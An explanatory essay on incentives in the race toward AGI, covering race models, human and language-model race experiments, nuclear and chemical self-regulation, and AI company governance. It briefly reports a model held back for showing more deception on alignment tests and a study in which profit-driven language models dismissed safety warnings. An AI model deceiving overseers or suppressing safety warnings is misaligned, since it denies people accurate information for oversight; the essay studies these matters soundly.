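Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more competitors are bad for the public in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), unlike in most markets. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and disaster becomes more likely.

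They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI causes a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, whoever wins, and that otherwise the winner gains $120 billion. On average, the winner loses $12 billion and every other firm loses $60 billion. Each firm is therefore better off trying to win, even though all of them would prefer that the race had never started.

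UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, says this helps to explain why some executives warn about AI, call for regulation and invest billions in it at the same time. That is a more generous explanation than the usual one, that the warnings are marketing. But the firms in the example don't have to race. Each would stop if it were certain that all the others had, because winning alone would lose it money. Each additional firm makes that certainty harder to get.

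Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, the extra resources make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

In Gan's model, too, a lab with more rivals races harder. The required value of a month of delay rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing power used for capability research rises from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum of 95%, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

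Those figures assume that the total danger at a given pace is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down as their number grows beyond three, because each lab's share of the prize becomes small. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Neither model lets customers choose a supplier for its safety. In Tsoy's model, businesses do extra safety training to win sales from their rivals. If buyers could see which frontier model was safer and cared enough to switch, some of the competition between developers would also encourage them to make their models safer, though it would do little to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

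### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab published its capabilities discoveries immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and none could win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all N labs equally, so each would get an Nth of the benefit of finishing sooner and an Nth of the added danger. Each lab would therefore weigh the two in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

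Armstrong's teams become more dangerous when they learn how far their rivals have got, but Gan's labs become safer because they receive the discoveries themselves and have no lead left to defend.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, which brings back part of the race. Labs could also hold back their best work. The model leaves out criminals, as well as foreign developers who would get the discoveries free without being part of the arrangement. It also assumes the prize stays at its full size, though a company that gives away every advance might have much less to win. The result is more useful for showing that the private lead drives the race than as a policy.

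The models differ on what happens when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the number of labs, N, and the ratio of the prize, Π, to a lab's basic value, B. Rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, they always slow down. With three, the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

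A large cut by a single lab does reduce the overall risk somewhat. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two go from 50% to 35%, because they now have a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The overall risk falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

The lab that slows down finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even with the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

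## When can rival developers restrain themselves without regulation?

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone gives up nearly all of its chance of winning the prize. But Gan's labs choose a pace once and keep to it, while real companies can watch their rivals and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when such responses are enough for two profit-seeking firms to develop AI at a safe pace without government help. The answer depends on how the danger compares with the profits from going faster, as it does in their *Racing to Ruin*.

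### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents how capable an AI can be before safety research and the institutions that have to control it fall behind, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per year.

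A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Pacing means that two firms advance along the threshold at speed g when they are level. If one firm is behind, it catches up at full speed, and the leader chooses when to pause for it.

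If two firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. If λ is smaller than that, each earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither would keep a promise to pace. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's own profit growth by (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress hurts it either way. If the firm is in the lead, slowing down also removes the danger until the rival catches up, but this is worth the lost profit only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

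Suppose that α is 40%, β is 30% and g is one half. These invented numbers give three regions.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

The middle region resembles the stag hunt described earlier. With a yearly risk of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits to each firm, compared with 6.7 for racing. They will still race if each expects the other to. A leader can't end the race by slowing down first. In one of the paper's cases, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

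A risk low enough for these firms to accept can be very high for everyone else. They race when the risk of a disaster is 4% a year, which adds up to a 33% chance within ten years. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the model has the same gap between private loss L and total harm H as the earlier examples. Self-restraint protects the public only when the danger to the firms themselves is large enough.

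Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms that can safely advance fairly quickly have less to gain by racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries in the table fall from 5% and 20% to 2% and 8%. But the model assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. In reality, a developer that estimates a higher threshold than its rival does could advance in good faith and appear to be cheating.

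### Hidden progress

To discourage cheating, each firm can threaten to race forever if it catches the other going too fast. The threat is weaker if cheating takes a long time to discover, and AI companies often have models that outsiders haven't seen. If a firm can secretly go at full speed for L years while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, g (as a fraction of full speed), it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival reacts. The rival can never close that gap, because both firms then go at full speed.

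With the same invented numbers, the paper's formula gives the longest delay in discovering a rival's progress at which pacing still works. The limit is about eight months at a yearly risk of 6%, and three years and four months at 10%. Above 20%, pacing works however long the delay, because even a firm that cheated successfully would be risking too much. Secrecy therefore does the most damage to pacing when the risk is moderate.

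Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress, because doing so gives their rivals less reason to race. For example, a firm could allow inspections by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The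 player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

These rules give each player a strong incentive to cheat a little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins the race and can expect about 99 units, even with the 90% cap. But if both always choose unsafe under that cap, each can expect only 6.8 units.

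Participants made the unsafe choice 64.0% of the time with the 10% cap, 55.8% with the 60% cap and 56.4% with the 90% cap. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A person's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The effect in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.048, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. After players had themselves chosen unsafe, the estimate is reversed, and those in the lead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

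The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe. This kind of matching makes the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model believable, but it also means that one reckless player can lead a careful one to choose unsafe too.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

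Individual models also played more uniformly than people did. People used all eleven common patterns of play identified in the study, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two. That model chose unsafe almost every time when the cap was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to danger much more sharply than people did.

In separate games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano did so 87% and 84% of the time. Instructions mattered far more than position. Where researchers tested it, telling a model to play as a risk-taker rather than cautiously raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

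It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed comprehension test on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Neither experiment is strong evidence of how companies would behave. Every player had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the unsafe play was due to rivalry. The setback hit only the winner, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ruins both firms, which is why restraint can be in their interest. Players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or send in an inspector, and their choices harmed nobody outside the game. Companies also have lawyers, boards and engineers who argue over decisions, and they have far more at stake than a bonus of at most £5.

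### The race to the top

Competition could also reward safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

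This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also accepts that competition can reduce safety and that his strategy involves a conflict, because a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

Replying in his newsletter, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too. He considers the safety standard they are copying "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think its spread justifies drawing them into the race. He also points out, as Amodei admits, that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get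 the job. Rival companies would then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold. Anthropic's example may raise that threshold faster by speeding up safety work throughout the industry, but its competition may also raise the frontier faster by pushing everyone to build more capable models sooner. Anthropic's strategy of competing while setting an example reduces the danger only if it raises the threshold more than the frontier, and nobody has measured either effect.

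The rewards also go to practices that outsiders can see. A recruit may know that a company publishes risk reports, but not whether its engineers skipped a test. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution, and proposes legislation.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators managed to police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Trout takes as his model for AI. Taylor and Wolak (2012) report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that one chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Rees drew on well over 100 interviews to explain how the industry changed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

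INPO had inspected plants more than 1,200 times by 2010, an average of over 16 inspections per plant. It grades the plants, and at a yearly meeting its president shows the chief executives everyone's grades by name. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". At first INPO also sent its written reports to the whole industry, but inspectors toned down their criticism because executives worried about what the reports might reveal. When INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner, the discussions became franker.

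Embarrassment alone did not always get plants to improve. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO repeatedly found that managers were failing to enforce standards. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive of the plant's owner and met him privately, but the next inspection still found many problems. INPO then assembled an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the owner's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes.

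The rate of unplanned shutdowns fell after Three Mile Island, most of all at the plants that had been least reliable. American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement. Taylor and Wolak also point to changes in federal oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded reliability.

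INPO has the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has about 4,000 employees. INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect too. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

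The programme set out more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and reported its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts the penalties companies can impose on one another.

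*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than other companies. One explanation is that membership let polluters look responsible without doing much. Outsiders couldn't easily tell them apart from members that had made a real effort.

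The study could have missed some benefits. If Responsible Care led non-members to clean up too, members would not look cleaner by comparison. Emissions are also a poor measure of the risk of a rare accident like Bhopal. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the whole industry was getting cleaner, but he mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency. By then the industry had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify.

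### Inspection and sanctions

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident could close every plant | The public blamed the whole industry |
| Inspection | INPO's own teams | Companies assessed themselves |
| Sanctions | Low grades in front of peers, higher premiums, pressure to replace managers, a regulator able to close the plant | Expulsion, which the association never used |
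| Outcome | Fewer unplanned shutdowns | No sign that members improved faster |

A shared reputation can explain why the nuclear and chemical industries both set up programmes to regulate themselves. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. But reputation can't explain why the nuclear programme worked better. The most likely reasons are inspection and sanctions, though two cases are too few to prove this and the industries differed in other ways. For example, most chemical companies stayed outside their industry's programme and could still benefit from any improvement in its image.

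Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a serious accident at one could bring strict laws for all. But AI developers have more to gain from taking risks. Regulators set the income of most nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, so cutting corners on safety could not win them a much larger share of the market. An AI developer that releases a better model a few months early may take a rival's customers.

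The threat of losing the whole industry may also weaken over time. Nuclear operators took it seriously because the country could get its electricity from other fuels. Taylor and Wolak contrast them with the banks that took excessive risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had less reason to police one another because the economy couldn't do without them. AI developers will be in a position similar to the banks' if businesses and governments come to depend so heavily on their models that no government would dare shut them down.

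## What inside a company pulls it away from its own safety aims?

The race models treat each developer as a single player with a single goal. A real developer has thousands of staff, as well as directors and shareholders, and their incentives differ. A company can therefore take risks that its founders promised to avoid, even when no rival is close behind.

### Rewarding the work that shows

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) studies employees who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, employees give up some of that bonus for each hour they spend on anything else. They shift effort to the rewarded task, and the employer may lose more on the neglected one than it gains.

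Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending x hours on new features and y hours on testing. The features bring in 10√x thousand dollars of revenue, and the testing prevents accidents that would have cost the company 10√y thousand dollars. The company can measure the revenue but not the prevented accidents. She takes equal pride in both kinds of work, which is worth 5% of the money they earn or save, and the company may add a bonus of b% of revenue. She then maximises (5 + b)√x + 5√y, which gives x/y = ((5 + b)/5)².

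| Bonus on revenue | Hours on features | Hours on testing | Weekly revenue | Accident costs avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $44,700 | $44,700 | $89,400 |
| 5% | 32 | 8 | $56,600 | $28,300 | $84,900 |
| 10% | 36 | 4 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

With a 10% bonus, revenue rises by a third, but the company is $9,400 a week worse off. The bonus might persuade the employee to work longer, but she would have to work 50 hours for the company to do as well as it did without a bonus, and she would spend only five of those hours on testing. The company bears all the accident costs in this example, so making it pay for harm to outsiders wouldn't fix the problem.

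Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes pay a flat salary even when it can measure part of the work. Another option is to assign the work it can't measure to a separate job. A separate safety team fits that advice, but it needs the power to delay a release that would earn other employees bonuses.

A developer could try to measure safety, but people can manipulate the measure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Outside testers are also tempted to make their tests easy if developers prefer to hire lenient testers.

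AI tools could also filter the safety warnings that reach managers. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), language models with a profit objective were more likely to dismiss borderline safety warnings, while an equally forceful safety objective produced no shift. The experiment used a simplified scenario with one document at a time. Its severity scale also did not distinguish danger to people from damage to the business, so some models may have been rating business damage.

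### How owners who care end up with a company that doesn't

Shareholders could tell managers to be more careful, and Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) assume in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that many would like to. The usual reply, from Milton Friedman, is that a company should make money and let its owners give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if the owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. For example, shareholders can't use their dividends to recall a dangerous AI model once criminals have copied it.

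Takeovers are one cause of "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to pursue profit against their owners' wishes. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it is careful and $112 if it is careless, and carelessness costs outsiders $40 per share. If every shareholder gives outsiders' losses half the weight of her own, carelessness earns her $12 per share but counts as a $20 loss to her, so she would vote for care.

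Now a bidder who cares only about profit offers $108 a share. A small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. If she sells and the bid fails, she has $108 instead of a share worth $100. If the bid succeeds, the bidder can usually force holdouts to sell at the same price. She may as well sell, and the same is true of everyone else, so the company goes to this bidder even though every shareholder would have voted for care.

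The law can push directors the same way. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

A company that nobody can take over still has to raise money. If a developer promises to give up profitable releases, investors may demand a larger share of the company for the same money. The developer would then buy fewer chips than a rival that makes no such promise.

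### Shareholders who own the victims too

Index funds and pension funds own parts of nearly every large company. If an AI system shut down hospitals, banks and airlines, these investors would lose money on all of them, so they have a reason to want AI developers to be careful. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon makes this argument about climate change, saying that a big fund manager could gain overall by getting the oil companies it partly owns to pollute less.

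In the earlier invented example, a disaster does $500 billion of harm and costs the developer $20 billion. Suppose it would also cost other listed companies $200 billion. An investor who owned the same fraction of every company would want the developer to act as if it had $220 billion at stake and spend 200·ln 22, or about $618 million, on safety. That would close about three quarters of the gap between the $139 million the developer would spend on its own and the social optimum of $782 million. The rest of the gap would remain because share prices don't include most of the value of lost lives.

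The argument weakens when someone else has control. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price in November 2026. A founder with most of his wealth in one company loses very little when a hospital chain's shares fall. The founders have pledged 80% of their stakes to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but donors also want a higher price so they can give more.

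Staff paid in shares are in a similar position, and when they can sell also matters. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, while other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Someone who plans to sell soon gains from a successful release before the sale, but loses no money on those shares if a disaster happens afterwards. The same is true of early investors who want to cash out, and limited liability already caps their losses.

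Amazon and Google also profit from Anthropic's growth as owners and suppliers. Each holds a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has promised each of them more than $100 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

But founder control also protects a company against amoral drift, because no one can buy it without the founders' consent. Whether this makes the company safer depends on what the founders want. Nottingham argues in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead research towards superintelligence, and that many of them won't choose an employer on pay alone. If so, a developer that ignored safety could lose people it cannot replace.

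### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. That summer Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this would be faster and cheaper than developing a new aircraft.

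The 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The final version could act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so managers could calculate that keeping the changes small enough to avoid this training would save Boeing $150 million.

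After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that cost and schedule pressure had undermined safety at Boeing. In 2013, employees agreed not to describe the flight-control software MCAS as a new function, because that might mean more certification work and pilot training. A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks on the agency's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also blamed the agency's weak oversight.

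MCAS forced down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. Boeing's direct costs were about $20 billion, more than 130 times the sum at stake in the Southwest discount, and it also lost hundreds of orders.

The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which puts the harm from the deaths at $4.9 billion. Boeing lost about four times that, and much of the money went to compensate airlines. Its own loss L was therefore much closer to the total harm H than a frontier developer's would be in a catastrophe. A company that weighed those costs correctly would have fixed the software. But Boeing's managers had to meet budgets and deadlines every month, and many of them probably thought they had ruled out the remote possibility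 of a crash. Boeing's chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million in pension and share benefits.

The directors did not pay either. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue them over claims that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

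OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The staff may have acted out of loyalty as well as for money, but either way the board's legal power had little effect without their support.

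OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In October 2025 they accepted a revised plan that made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

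OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) goes further than an ordinary public benefit charter. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or give up control, and the state can take disputes to court.

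The agreement is weak because it requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the same people can run both bodies. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. If OpenAI's structure put off buyers in a share offering, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. Such a request would be an example of amoral drift through competition for capital.

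In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and showed "higher levels of deception", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers and does not mention the nonprofit's committee. The committee may have helped in private, but the company had other reasons for caution two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay than that its structure makes it do so.

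### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is looser on safety than OpenAI's, because directors can favor profit when they balance these interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the people an AI system harms cannot.

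The company therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, but Boston 25 News reports that the fourth needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis points out that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

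Before the share offering, a supermajority of investors could abolish Anthropic's trust, according to Fortune. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. These two groups have the most of their own money in the company. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees, who come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Unlike Boeing's board at the time of the MAX, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

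Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges a conflict between mission and profit. It warns that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warns that new models could arrive so quickly that the company has too little time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

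Investors did not seem worried that safety would cost them much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Buyers may believe that safety is good for business, or they may expect the company to choose profit when the two conflict, and the price is consistent with either view.

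Anthropic has also committed to spending that makes slowing down expensive. The Tech Portal puts the total at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, which brought in about $79 billion more. It could afford a long delay to one model, but probably not several years of slow growth.

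On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. These positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model it thought dangerous but otherwise keep up with its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay the share offering.

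Anthropic can point to revenue it has given up. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. The first choice is better evidence that it puts safety ahead of revenue, because a company short of chips might skip video for purely commercial reasons. The Straits Times doesn't link either choice to the trust. The trust's visible acts are appointments, such as adding Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, to the board in April 2026. Trustees could also have an effect that outsiders never see, if executives drop plans they expect the board to reject.

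## Do military pressures lead states to accept more AI risk than is good for everyone?

A government can order every company on its territory to slow down, but it can't order another government to. Two states that both fear an AI disaster may therefore press on because each expects the other to. In the main models of this situation, states can end up taking more risk than is best for them jointly, but the models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop the race. In practice, armed forces have a mixed safety record, and some have kept very dangerous machines safe for decades.

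### The security dilemma

States face a security dilemma when one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. If one country builds missile defences, its neighbour can no longer count on its own missiles to deter an attack, and may build more. Both countries have then spent money and neither is safer.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI is hard to classify as either. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws in another country's software. A rival that hears about the model can't tell which use its owner intends.

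Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that weakening a rival can be useful, since it may deter an attack. But the rival's response can leave both sides worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

He worries that AI could similarly speed up war. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side may have to take people out of its own decisions to keep up. High-speed trading has already contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. A regulator can halt all trading in a market at once, but nobody has that power over armies.

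### Is it an arms race?

Scharre nevertheless denies that countries are in an AI arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4% or 5%. US military spending on AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. That figure is now old, but Scharre's main warning, that the mere belief in a race could lead armed forces to cut testing short, doesn't depend on it.

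His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. It was one of four crashes during development, which killed 30 people in all. The programme's manager later blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that armed forces can rush their tests even without a close foreign rival, though a rival would give them another reason to do so.

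Armed forces also accept accidents that a company could not. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war operations between 2006 and 2020. Scharre writes that military institutions regard such deaths as tragic but unavoidable. An organisation used to that level of risk may not notice when a new technology adds to it.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that technological superiority is not the same as security, though he understood why the United States wants better technology than its adversaries. Judging by nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he expected complex new technologies to bring sabotage, unplanned effects and accidents, and being ahead of a rival does not protect a country from its own accidents.

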